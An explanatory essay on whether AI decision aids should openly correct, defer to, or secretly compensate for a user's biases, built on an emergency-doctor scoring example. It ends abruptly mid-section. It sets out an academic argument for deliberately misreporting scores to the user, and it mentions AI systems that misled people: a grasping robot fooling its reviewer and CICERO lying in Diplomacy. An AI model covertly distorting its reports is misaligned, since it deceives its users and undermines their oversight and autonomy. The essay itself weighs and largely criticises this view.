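# Should an AI System Correct or Compensate for a Human Partner's Biases?

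## How an AI system can respond to a partner's bias

In AI-assisted decision-making, a software system supplies an estimate or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers have all worked this way. The pair is meant to decide better than either would alone, because software and people tend to make different mistakes. Some human mistakes consistently lean in one direction, however, and a system with enough records of one person's decisions can predict them. Its designers must then decide how it should respond. The system can point out the error and try to change the person's judgement (correction), give its honest estimate and leave the judgement to the person (deference), or change its own behaviour so that the joint result is right even though the person's error remains (compensation).

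Suppose a decision-support system in an emergency department gives a doctor a severity score out of 10 for each patient, and the hospital admits anyone at 5 or above. The doctor reads every score two points too low, so she treats a patient with a reported 7 as a 5. A patient arrives whose severity the system correctly estimates at 6.

If the system defers, it reports 6, and the doctor acts on 4 and sends the patient home. If it corrects, it reports 6 and adds a warning, for instance that she treated her last hundred patients as two points less ill than they turned out to be. If she then corrects her whole error, she acts on 6. If she corrects half of it, she acts on 5, which is just enough to admit this patient. If she ignores the warning, she still acts on 4 and sends him home. If the system compensates, it reports 8 without mentioning her habit. She takes off her usual two points, acts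 on 6 and admits him.

Let *e* be the system's honest estimate, *m* the message it sends and *b* the doctor's bias, here −2. The doctor acts on *m* + *b*. The team goal, meaning the outside measure of a good joint decision, requires her to act on *e*, so the system compensates by sending *m* = *e* − *b*. If its honest estimate is 6, it reports 8. This method fails near the top of the scale, which stops at 10. An honest estimate of 9 would require a report of 11, so the doctor receives a 10 whether the honest estimate is 8, 9 or 10.

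### Intervention, inference, compensation and deference

Swaminathan and Danks give the fullest defence of the reported 8. *When Can My AI Lie?* (2023) asks whether a developer may deploy an algorithm with adjustments that its user does not know about, in order to counteract the user's biases. By 2024 the pair had distinguished three responses to bias, which they called intervention, inference and compensation. Intervention targets the biased judgement itself, for example by warning the doctor. Inference leaves the judgement alone and adjusts the decision afterwards, so if the doctor enters a 4, software adds two points before anyone acts on it. Compensation adjusts what reaches the doctor before she decides.

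Inference and compensation can lead to the same decision about a patient, but they differ in who makes it. Under inference, the doctor no longer makes the final decision, whether or not she has been told. Under compensation, she still does, using a number that the system has adjusted.

In all three responses, the AI system does something about the bias. A fourth response, deference, is to do nothing about it, and it belongs on the list partly because regulators lean towards it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. That call makes most sense if the clinician is to receive an honest output and judge it for herself. Deference is also the baseline for judging the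 other responses, since the benefit of reporting 8 depends on how much harm would result from giving this doctor an honest 6. Sometimes deference is the right response, because what looks like a bias may be a value that the user is entitled to hold.

### Compensation in action and compensation in messages

A system can compensate for a partner's bias without misreporting anything. Suppose a driver-assistance system shares the brakes with a driver who reacts half a second late. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres in that time, so the system starts braking 10 metres sooner. The hospital system could similarly report 6, let the doctor decide, and book a next-morning check for any patient she sends home with a score of 5 or more. In both cases, the system compensates through its actions. When the hospital system reports 8, it compensates through a message, specifically an adjusted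 report, which is a message that the system has moved away from its own best estimate because it expects the user to misuse that estimate.

Much of the ethical dispute concerns only adjusted reports. Early braking raises fewer objections, although a driver who never learns of it may come to overrate his reflexes. A system can also offset a bias with messages that are still true. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's review of how people and AI systems work together, describes a 2021 experiment on planning helicopter routes. When the advisory system generated one specific flight path, pilots tended to follow it even where a better one would have saved fuel and time. When the display showed the constraints on the flight and several possible paths, they were more likely to pick the best route. A designer who knows this can leave out the single recommended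 path, changing the message to offset a predicted error while keeping everything on the display accurate.

To adjust its report, the AI system also needs a model of the person, which in the doctor's case is a single number, −2. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that an AI agent able to build mental models, or representations of what a human believes and how she will react, could also use them to manipulate her for some greater good. This behaviour can arise from ordinary cooperation, without malice or a badly specified objective, and algorithms that optimise for it already exist.

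People also compensate for one another. Social psychologists have long studied social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working collectively. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation: The effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, tested for the opposite effect, which they named social compensation. They hypothesized that people will work harder in a group than alone if they expect their co-workers to perform poorly on a meaningful task.

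Later evidence is more mixed. *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), a meta-analysis of 622 effect sizes from a total sample of 320,632, found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. Teams produced gains or losses depending on how the work was organised, particularly on whether a member's own contribution was dispensable and whether members could compare themselves with one another. The meaningfulness of the task, which is part of the 1991 hypothesis, made no detectable difference. The finding on dispensability fits social compensation rather well, since a weak partner makes one's own contribution harder to do without, but the meta-analysis compared teamwork with individual work and did not isolate expectations about a weak partner.

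The human precedent is also limited. A student who does extra work on a joint project because her partner is slow compensates through her actions, without telling him anything false about the project. Social compensation is therefore a fair model for the early braking but a poor one for the reported 8.

### What makes an error a bias

An AI system can compensate for a partner's errors only if they tend in one direction. If a doctor misread scores by two points in either direction at random, no fixed adjustment could offset the mistakes. Psychologists also use the word "bias" to mean errors with a direction. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for AI systems that take account of human irrationality, defines a cognitive bias as a systematic pattern of deviation from rationality in how people process, interpret or recall information.

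Defining bias this way requires a standard from which decisions can deviate, and that standard is open to argument. The National Academies committee ties bias to one ideal, the maximisation of subjective expected utility (choosing the option with the highest value once each outcome is weighted by how likely the chooser thinks it is). Critics have attacked that ideal as an account of human decisions from the beginning. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people are only approximately rational. The committee adds that most named biases describe how human decisions differ from rational ones, but do not explain how people decide.

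The standard for the doctor is easier to state. It is how ill her patients turn out to be. But a two-point gap between her rating and the system's does not show which is wrong. The committee notes that AI systems that learned from patients in one setting can give skewed recommendations in another. If this system overrates severity by two points at her hospital, her 4 is accurate, the bias is the system's, and reporting an 8 would obscure her accurate judgement.

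Researchers have identified about 200 cognitive biases since the 1950s, according to Gulati and colleagues, and no theory of where they come from is widely accepted. Three of these biases matter especially when a person and an AI system make decisions together.

Anchoring is the pull that an initial figure or suggestion exerts on later judgement. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports an experiment in which the AI model was right about 60% of the time and people working alone 61.9% of the time, yet the two agreed in only 62.3% of trials. Each was right in some cases where the other was wrong, so a good partnership could have beaten both. In the groups that worked with the AI and had their time for each decision varied according to its confidence, accuracy was 61% without explanations and 61.9% with them, no better than people alone. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its answer did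 clearly worse than people who had not. Part of that difference may come from time pressure, because those working alone had 25 seconds per decision, longer than the others had on average.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality warrants. In the evidence the National Academies committee reviewed, people were 30 to 60% more likely to make an error when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they got no advice. In one experiment, air traffic controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may over-trust polished, confident output that comes without an explanation, and that those who don't trust the tools may not use them. But the University of Michigan account describes a study in the medical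 journal *JAMA* in which biased AI models misled clinicians even when the output included explanations. A designer who wanted to compensate for automation bias might have the system display less confidence than its calculations support, which would again be an adjusted report.

A less familiar bias is neglecting the overlap between one's own evidence and the AI's. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a serious infection at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A blood test result then makes infection four times as likely relative to no infection, so the odds become even and the chance 50%. The AI system, using the same blood test, also reports 50%. If the doctor treats this report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%, having counted one test twice. The National Academies committee finds that people tend to take in the AI's recommendation first and then gather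 information to agree or disagree with it, so the two judgements are not independent. This supports the concern only indirectly, because the finding is about the AI's influence and does not measure double counting.

Experience may not correct such errors. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 participants played a naval game with delayed feedback, in which one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send out in defence and another how many to send to attack. Participants changed their decisions more sharply after bad results than after good ones, but they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the failure and blamed the wrong adviser. The sample is small and a game differs from clinical work, but emergency doctors also usually learn late, if at all, what happened to patients they sent home.

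### Policies, rewards and equilibria

Arguments about compensation borrow terms from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The doctor's policy is to subtract two from the score and admit at 5 or above. The system's policy might be to report its estimate, or to report its estimate plus two. Reward is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase, and the system's designers choose how to calculate it.

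Suppose the reward is minus the square of the gap between the severity the doctor acts on and the true severity. If the true severity is 6 and the system reports 6, she acts on 4 and the reward is −4. If it reports 8, she acts on 6 and the reward is 0, the maximum. A best response is the policy that does best given how the other party actually behaves, so the best response to this doctor is to add two to the true severity. The best response to a colleague who takes scores at face value is to report honestly.

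An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. For the patient whose true severity is 6, there are four combinations:

| | System reports 6 | System reports 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor subtracts two | She acts on 4 | She acts on 6 |
| Doctor takes the score at face value | She acts on 6 | She acts on 8 |

If both parties care only about the team goal, two of these pairings are equilibria: the unbiased doctor with the honest system, and the biased doctor with the system that adds two. In the second pairing, if the doctor dropped her bias and the software stayed the same, she would act on 8 and do worse than before. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, since either party could improve the result by changing alone. The reward is 0 in both equilibria, so a system learning from it has no reason to prefer the one in which the doctor reads scores correctly.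 A doctor with a habit does not choose her policy by comparing payoffs, but "equilibrium" here describes how stable a pairing is, however it came about.

### Who bears the result

The patient harmed by the doctor's error is an affected person, meaning someone who bears the result of the decision but is not the user. A defendant is in the same position when a judge consults a risk score. A hiker who plans solo walks with an AI assistant bears the result herself. If she reads every difficulty rating as two points lower than it is and the assistant defers to her, she ends up with sore legs from a harder trail than she expected. The risk was hers to take, and secretly raising the ratings would take part of that choice away from her.

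The case for deference is weaker with the patient, because he bears the consequences of an error that he did not make and probably knows nothing about. Swaminathan and Danks base their argument on cases like this. They hold that hidden adjustments are necessary when a human-AI system's decisions affect other people and its user is biased, a claim that does not cover the hiker. Many real cases are mixed. The driver who brakes late endangers both himself and anyone on the crossing.

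## The case for quiet compensation

Nandhini Swaminathan, a computer scientist, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, developed their defence of compensation at the University of California, San Diego. Their original example is a clinician whose conscious and unconscious racial biases keep certain patients from getting the care they need. The hospital's software has a record of how she treated similar patients. Swaminathan and Danks argue that the software's developer may let it overstate or understate the severity of a patient's symptoms so that she chooses the right treatment.

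Across their texts, the argument rests on five premises:

1. People who use decision software have predictable biases, and these biases harm others.
2. Open ways of dealing with the biases meet resistance or fail.
3. Taking the decision away from the human is unacceptable.
4. A system that learns from results will come to compensate anyway.
5. The duty to be honest is real, but weightier moral considerations can override it.

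They conclude that a developer may build hidden compensation into a system under certain conditions, including that the patient would likely consent and that the system involves as little deception as possible.

The argument is most persuasive when all its premises are true of the same case. Suppose the hospital has repeatedly warned the doctor who reads every score two points low, she has not changed, and the hospital will not let software overrule her. If the system reports an honest 6, she treats it as a 4 and sends a sick man home. Anyone who insists on reporting the 6 has to explain to him why her claim to an accurate number matters more than his need for a hospital bed.

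### From biased doctors to doctors with other goals

Swaminathan and Danks presented *When Can My AI Lie?* at a conference in 2022 and posted it in 2023. In an April 2024 paper, they made the broader claim that strategic deception can improve how human-AI teams work. Swaminathan took the moral claim further in her master's thesis, *Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems* (2024). She argues that developers sometimes need to compensate for a user's bias when others face serious harm, and that deceiving the user may even be a duty if the patient would consent.

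*AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) is the October 2024 revision of the pair's April paper, published under a new title. It now starts from the fact that people hold different values, and the proposal to handle this by adapting an AI system to each user. The team goal, G, is now an accurate diagnosis, while the doctor's personal goal, H, includes the chance to perform new and interesting surgeries. She therefore judges patients to be more in need of an operation than they are. The system learns to report them as less ill to offset the upward adjustment it predicts she will make.

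Suppose this surgeon operates on anyone at 7 or above and adds two points to every score. A patient at 5 does not need surgery, so the system reports 3 and she does not operate. The arithmetic is the same as in the emergency department, but the moral situation is different. The emergency doctor wants to admit people who are ill enough, and she misreads the number. If she discovered the adjustment, she might resent the method, but she would have got the result she wanted. The surgeon would discover that her own software had been preventing operations she wanted to perform.

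This harms the user's autonomy (her right and ability to make her own decisions) much more, and it requires somebody to rank the two goals. In 2023 Swaminathan and Danks did not require the team's goal (G) to outweigh the user's own (H). For a misread score this was hardly necessary, since nobody defends misreading. The October paper adds that G must have significantly more moral weight than H. That is easy to accept when H is doing interesting surgery, but harder when a doctor operates less often than her colleagues because she gives more weight to a patient's fear of surgery.

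The two cases also differ when the correction is open. A warning gives the emergency doctor information that she would probably want. But Swaminathan and Danks argue that teaching a user to hold different values would also infringe her autonomy, because it would aim to make users more alike. This worry is reasonable in the surgeon's case, but it is no reason to withhold a warning from a doctor who has only got the numbers wrong.

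The clinician in the 2023 paper could fall on either side of this divide. If her bias is unconscious, she may be horrified to learn of it and want help. If she knowingly gives some patients worse care because of their race, she is pursuing a goal and would learn nothing new from a warning. Swaminathan and Danks treat the two cases together, although the case for hiding the adjustment is much stronger when the clinician discriminates knowingly.

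### The evidence that open methods fail

The American Medical Association's ethical principles require doctors to report colleagues who are deficient in character. Swaminathan and Danks contend that such reporting has repeatedly proved difficult and ineffective against bias, and they cite a 2007 article by John Hoberman on how physicians think about race. In the October paper, they make the broader claim that alternatives have proved ineffective in many domains, and they also cite an article about reporting bad news on software projects and another about whistleblowing by doctors.

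These sources concern people speaking up inside organisations. A doctor may keep quiet about a colleague because she fears for her career or a friendship, or because she doubts that anyone will act. These reasons do not apply to software that shows the colleague a warning, at the moment of decision, that she has been reading scores too low. The colleague may ignore the warning, but doctors' reluctance to report each other is not evidence that she will.

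Swaminathan considers two other remedies, education and grievance committees, and objects that neither brings swift, discernible change. She has a point about speed, since next year's training course cannot help a patient who is in the waiting room now. But a warning at the moment of decision is as fast as an adjusted report.

Swaminathan does address such warnings, claiming that users' biases lead them to ignore suggestions. She cites three sources for this, all about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. They are Cass Sunstein's article on nudges that fail, a review of a book by Sunstein, and a law article on nudging judges away from implicit bias, whose title presents behavioural science as a way to promote racial equity in sentencing. But a nudge can fail where a warning backed by a doctor's own record would succeed, or the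 other way round. To support the premise, she would need a comparison of doctors who receive a warning with doctors who receive adjusted scores, and she cites none.

Swaminathan also concedes that transparency is usually enough, with compensation only for rare lapses, when a user is unaware of her bias, wants the best for the people she affects and is open to learning. This removes much of the case for the reported 8, because the doctor who would mind the adjustment least, since it serves her own aim, is also the one most likely to listen to a warning. Hidden compensation is most useful against a user who would reject both its purpose and its method.

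### Leaving the doctor in charge

Inference adjusts the decision after the doctor has made it, so it would not require misleading her. Swaminathan objects that inference bypasses the user and does little for her skill, whereas compensation ensures that she eventually becomes competent. But an adjusted report seems unlikely to make her more competent, because the emergency doctor ends up admitting the right patients and so has good reason to think she already reads scores well.

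Swaminathan's examples from education don't close this gap. Some teaching software pretends to misunderstand the material, and students learn by correcting it. This pretence gives the student more reasoning to do, while the reported 8 gives the doctor less, because she never has to confront her mistake.

The doctor can act on anything she notices that the software missed, whether she keeps the final say or works under inference. If a patient looks worse than his score suggests, she can raise her rating by a point. Under inference, that point would still count, because the software would add its two points to whatever she entered.

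Other people may also read the adjusted score. Swaminathan imagines a system that exaggerates symptoms in a patient's digital record to make a doctor test for rare conditions. A specialist who later opens the same record has no habit of subtracting two and may take the 8 at face value. Under inference, the hospital could store the unadjusted 6 and the doctor's 4 separately, without falsifying anything.

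### If compensation is coming anyway

A mathematical argument and a simulation support the claim that learning systems will compensate regardless. Swaminathan and Danks also point to real systems that misled people. A robot hand trained on human judgements to grasp a ball learned to hover in front of the ball so that the reviewer thought it had succeeded. Meta's CICERO lied to its allies while trying to win the strategy game Diplomacy. Both cases show that a system can gain by misleading people, but neither system was offsetting a partner's bias for someone else's benefit.

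Chakraborti and Kambhampati's observation that manipulation can grow out of ordinary cooperation is more relevant, but it too concerns what machines may come to do, not whether developers should allow it. A hospital that expects its software to drift towards adjusted reports could require the displayed score to match the system's honest estimate. Swaminathan and Danks prefer to treat compensation as one of the designer's tools, and that position depends on the moral premise about honesty.

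### When honesty gives way

That premise is easy to accept in general, because few people think misleading someone is wrong whatever the stakes. It is harder to show that deceiving the doctor is a case where it is justified.

Swaminathan and Danks say that the patient would presumably consent if he knew in advance, and they are probably right. But people normally use consent to give up their own claims, and the software misleads the doctor. The patient's agreement shows that the deception serves him, but not that the doctor has lost her claim to an honest score.

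They also hold that deception becomes ethical when judged by its motive, citing a 2017 chapter by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell on why robots need to deceive. But motives are hard to check from outside. A hospital that earns money from each admission has two reasons to like software that adds two points, and the doctor can't see either one.

Proponents cite medical research as evidence that benevolent deception works. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied people with impaired hand movement, including patients with strokes and brain injuries. Such patients may be biased toward doing less than they can, out of habit or fear of failure. A robot measured the force or distance of a finger movement and displayed it on a screen. The researchers then changed the scale so that the patient had to push harder or move further to produce the same image.

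The deception could be large. *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) reported that the smallest distortion one motor-impaired person could notice was 46% for force and 45% for distance. *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004) found that distorted feedback led elderly participants to increase their force by 72.5% and a motor-impaired participant by 97.7%.

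The evidence for lasting benefit is much thinner. *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006) reports that all three patients improved over a six-week programme. With so few patients, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the manipulated display and how much from the exercise. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) tested a different distortion on 51 able-bodied people, magnifying their finger errors by 20%. This changed when each finger improved but did not speed up learning overall. Swaminathan's statement that misleading feedback has been "proven" to boost therapeutic efficacy is too strong.

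Even a large benefit would not transfer easily to the emergency department. The stroke patient is deceived for his own benefit, having come to the clinic to move better, while the doctor is deceived for someone else's. Secrecy may not have been necessary in the clinic either. *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006) found that the changes in movement held up when participants knew beforehand that the display might be distorted. A therapist could therefore ask permission first, but a doctor who knew that her scores might be inflated could subtract more to offset the inflation.

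The thesis also relies on *When AI doctors lie about diagnosis* (2024), in which Mao, Hu and Kim had laypeople judge a human or AI doctor who told the full truth, a partial lie or a full lie, with both lies meant to help the patient. Swaminathan highlights that participants found a full lie more acceptable from an AI doctor than from a human one. Overall, though, they accepted the full lie least, and the truth and the partial lie about equally.

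The reasons behind these ratings are also an argument against the transfer. Acceptance depended on how much the lie violated the patient's autonomy and how much it helped the patient psychologically. Misleading a frightened patient may comfort them, but misleading the emergency doctor violates her autonomy without comforting her.

Andres Rosero and colleagues found a similar tolerance when they asked almost 500 people about imaginary robots. According to The Star's *Sweet little lies* (2024), most respondents would put up with a healthcare robot that misled a patient to spare him unnecessary pain, but a majority rejected a robot that secretly filmed people. Software that secretly records a doctor's mistakes and uses the record to alter what she sees resembles both robots. Rosero cautions in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) that written scenarios give only baseline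 findings, and that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more about how people react.

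## The case for open correction

A hospital whose software secretly inflates a score to 8 has to justify misleading its own doctor. Open correction doesn't mislead her, but she may ignore the warning and send the patient home. Anyone arguing for open correction therefore has to show how an honest score benefits patients as well as the doctor.

### What the doctor loses by not knowing

When the doctor sees an 8, she believes that the software rates this patient at 8. She may repeat the number to him, his family or the nurse on the next shift, unknowingly misinforming them. If she learns that the score was altered, she will have no way to tell which of her other scores were too. Swaminathan and Danks accept that users who discover compensation may see it as a betrayal and disregard the system entirely.

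This appeal to honesty may not outweigh a sick man's need for a bed. The argument from learning is harder to dismiss because it concerns other patients. Suppose the system has raised every score by two points for a year. A patient reported as an 8 turns out to be about as ill as a 6, as she expected. Her habit of discounting the scores was a mistake when they were unadjusted, but the adjustment has made it accurate, and she may even advise junior doctors to take a couple of points off.

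Then she covers a shift at another hospital, where the software reports unadjusted scores. It gives a patient a 6, but she treats it as a 4 and sends him home. The first hospital has protected its own patients but left everyone else she treats exposed to her error.

Some evidence suggests that habits formed with software persist after people stop using it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes clinicians who made biased judgements with help from a biased AI model and kept making them after losing access to it. This finding supports the argument only by analogy, because these clinicians picked up their error from the software, whereas the emergency doctor already had hers.

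Honest scores alone might not teach her much either, since players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game often blamed the wrong adviser. This is a reason to add a warning, which can connect the bad outcomes to her habit.

### Who answers for the decision

Doctors and judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and they can give good ones only if they know what they based those decisions on. Suppose a judge treats every defendant as two points less dangerous than the risk score indicates, and the software compensates by adding two points to each score. A defendant who scored 6 is now reported as an 8, and his lawyer has to argue against a number that isn't anyone's estimate of the risk.

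The developer could keep a private log of the original scores and the adjustments. An investigator could then reconstruct what happened, but the judge still couldn't explain the decision accurately when making it, and the defendant couldn't challenge the adjustment. Part of the responsibility for the decision would have shifted to a developer whom neither of them could question.

A warning makes it clearer who is responsible. If the doctor saw the system's unadjusted score of 6 and a record of her past errors, and still sent the patient home, the hospital can fairly ask her why.

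### When the system has misjudged her

How well an adjusted report works depends on the system's estimate of the user's bias. Let *e* again be the honest estimate of severity, *b* the doctor's actual bias, and *k* the bias the system expects. The system reports *e* − *k*, and the doctor acts on *e* − *k* + *b*. If *k* equals *b*, she acts on *e*. Otherwise, the value she acts on differs from *e* by *b* − *k*, the full error in the system's estimate of her bias.

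Suppose that the system expects −2 and so adds two points to every score. The hospital still admits anyone at 5 or above.

| Doctor's actual bias | Honest 4, reported as 6 | Honest 6, reported as 8 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, as expected | Acts on 4, sends home correctly | Acts on 6, admits correctly |
| 0 | Acts on 6, admits wrongly | Acts on 8, admits correctly |
| −4 | Acts on 2, sends home correctly | Acts on 4, sends home wrongly |

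The middle row could occur if the doctor has taken a refresher course or a colleague is using her login. The reported 8 still leads to the right admission decision, since the patient needed a bed anyway. The harm is to patients with milder cases, who are admitted when they don't need a bed. In the bottom row, compensation is no worse than an honest score alone, because a doctor who subtracts four from the honest score would have acted on 2.

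A warning can also be out of date. If the doctor has already dropped her habit and the system tells her to read scores higher, she might overcorrect and admit the patient at 4. But she can see both the 4 and the claim about her habit, so she may notice that the claim is no longer true.

The system may also be wrong about the patient. If it overrates severity by two points at this hospital, the doctor's habit helps correct the error, and compensating for her habit removes that protection. The system scores a man whose true severity is 4 as a 6, reports an 8 to compensate, and she admits him wrongly. A warning about her habit would give her a claim she could dispute, provided that it was based on what happened to her patients. If it was based only on her rating people lower than the system does, it would repeat the system's error.

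People may not use that chance well. The National Academies committee rejects the common assumption that people can oversee an AI system and independently correct its errors. In one experiment it reviewed, image analysts who received recommendations from an automated target-recognition system rarely did better than the analysts or the system alone.

The committee explains that people do not judge independently of the AI. Suppose a doctor and a system each miss one serious illness in ten. If their misses are independent and either one's alarm is enough, together they miss only one in a hundred. If the doctor mostly follows the system, the rate climbs back towards one in ten. An honest score therefore lets her catch the system's errors, but whether she does partly depends on how and when she sees it.

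### Ways to correct a user

The simplest form of correction is a warning that a particular error is likely. For example, BIT suggests that an AI assistant could tell someone planning a project that people usually underestimate how long projects take and how much they cost. Such a warning is quick to read but easy to dismiss, because readers can assume they are the exception.

Evidence about the user's own decisions is harder to dismiss. The hospital system could show the doctor the patients she sent home with scores of 5 or 6, and how many came back. BIT gives a similar example from investing, in which an assistant tells a client that her recent choices have drifted from her stated goal of steady, long-term saving towards higher risk, and asks whether she meant to change her strategy. The assistant needs to ask because the drift might be deliberate, and it cannot tell from her choices alone.

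Asking for the user's judgement first keeps it independent of the AI's. The doctor examines the patient and enters her own rating before the score appears. The National Academies committee reports that whether the person or the AI goes first significantly affects the quality of decisions. The order also helps to locate the error. If she enters 6 unaided, then sees a score of 6 and acts on 4, she is misreading the software. If she enters 4 unaided, she may be underrating her patients, which a lesson on how to read scores would not fix.

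Finally, the system can teach a better method. A doctor who counts the same blood test twice, once in her own estimate and once through the software's, could learn to ask which evidence the software has already used. She could then ask the same question about a specialist's letter or a colleague's opinion.

Behavioural scientists would call this last approach boosting, which Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguished from nudging in 2017. Boosting builds a person's competence to make good decisions, while nudging only steers the choice at hand. The hospital is nudging the doctor if its screen has "admit" already selected for every patient at 5 or above and she must click to change it. She may admit more of the right patients without understanding scores any better. If she moves to a hospital with a different screen, she loses the nudge but can still use any method she has learned.

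Warnings fall between the two. BIT classifies its warnings as nudges, but a doctor who takes one seriously also learns something about herself. The reported 8 does not fit either description well, because it changes the facts she has to work with without changing her competence.

### What AI developers ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published documents that describe how each company's general-purpose models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency.

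Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that the first of these means a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, and the second means it should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The reported 8 would fall short of both.

OpenAI's Model Spec takes a middle position on unrequested correction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email. The model may suggest that he might regret sending it and help him think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of his eventual decision as one he has already made. According to the passage, a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse.

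The best defence of the reported 8 is that the doctor would want the patient admitted if she thought about it, and she probably would. Under the Spec's approach, the AI would still tell her and let her decide, even if she then decides badly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also says that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. thezvi notes that the 2026 revision leaves these commitments unchanged. They cover every use of the models, including software that a hospital builds on one. OpenAI separately promises that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but this promise applies only to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Other developers are encouraged, but not required, to keep it. Whether a hospital could have its software report the 8 would therefore depend largely on whether the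 adjustment counts as manipulation.

Like flattery, compensation moves the system's message away from its best estimate because of who will read it, though it offsets the reader's bias instead of going along with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI's February 2025 revision already asked for a model that acts as a "firm sounding board". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the current text lets users and developers explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

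Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments. It also quotes OpenAI's principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. A doctor who learned about the adjusted scores would have to wonder, for each one, whether the unadjusted score would have been better.

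Anthropic's approach differs in form. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow such documents, cites Anthropic as saying that it trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that it uses the constitution to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. thezvi contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. This could matter in a case like the doctor's, because an outsider can check a message against a rule more easily than against a character trait. But a model with good character might cope better when no rule fits.

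Both documents set out what a company wants from its own models, so neither settles what the hospital should do. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. A hospital that trains its own scoring software would have to write and enforce its own rule on honest scores.

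### Resistance, fatigue and sameness

Evidence can shift even strongly held beliefs, although many people dislike being told that they are wrong and some will ignore any warning. BIT cites an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and a chatbot tried to refute it with evidence, which reduced their belief by 20%. If the doctor corrected only 20% of her two-point error, though, she would act as if the patient at 6 were at 4.4 and still send him home. She may well correct more, since she is probably less attached to a habit of misreading numbers than a believer is to a conspiracy theory.

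If she doesn't, the hospital could still use other open measures, such as asking a second doctor to look at any patient with a score of 5 or more whom she wants to discharge. Swaminathan and Danks themselves say that we should not deceive or compensate if there is another way to reach the moral goal. Their case therefore works only if neither warnings nor a second opinion can keep the user from doing harm.

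A doctor who gets a warning with every patient will also tire of the warnings and soon stop reading them. The system can largely avoid this by warning her only when her habit would change the decision. She misreads every score, but she makes the wrong decision only for patients at 5 and 6. She still correctly admits those at 7 and above and sends home those at 4 and below. If patients were spread evenly over the scores from 1 to 10, she would need a warning for one in five.

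Clubic describes a more everyday example of restraint from the Model Spec. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and then place the order if he confirms. When he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all.

This objection has a commercial side. Companies often train AI models on users' ratings, and users may give a low rating to an answer that annoys them even if it helps them later. BIT proposes teaching the people who rate answers during training to reward "helpful friction", such as a prompt to re-examine an assumption. Without a change like this, developers who optimise for approval may build systems that flatter their users.

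Swaminathan and Danks raise the more fundamental objection that training makes users more alike and intrudes on their autonomy. This objection is weak in the emergency doctor's case, because she can learn what a 6 means without changing what she cares about.

The objection has more force for the surgeon who likes interesting operations, but it also applies to compensation. If three surgeons add zero, one and two points to every score, a compensating system reports a patient at 5 as 5, 4 and 3 respectively, and all three act on 5. They keep their different values but can no longer act on them. An open system would report 5 to all three and argue for the team's standard. A surgeon who disagreed could say so and perhaps persuade the hospital to change the standard.

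Open correction can still make people more alike, especially when one system advises thousands of them. BIT describes an experiment with faces designed to look equally happy and sad. People judged 53% of the faces sad, and an AI model trained on those judgements classified 65% as sad. People who then received the model's advice judged 61% sad, a shift that did not occur when the advice came from other people. If a correcting system has the wrong standard, it could push every doctor who follows its advice towards the same error. The developer therefore needs good evidence that a user's habit is an error before the system corrects it.

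## The case for deferring to the human, and the problem of telling a bias from a value

Correction and compensation both go wrong when the system mistakes a sound habit for an error, a danger that deference avoids. Deference also differs from the flattery that researchers have tested for in AI models, because the system gives the doctor an honest estimate even when she will not like it.

### What the doctor may know

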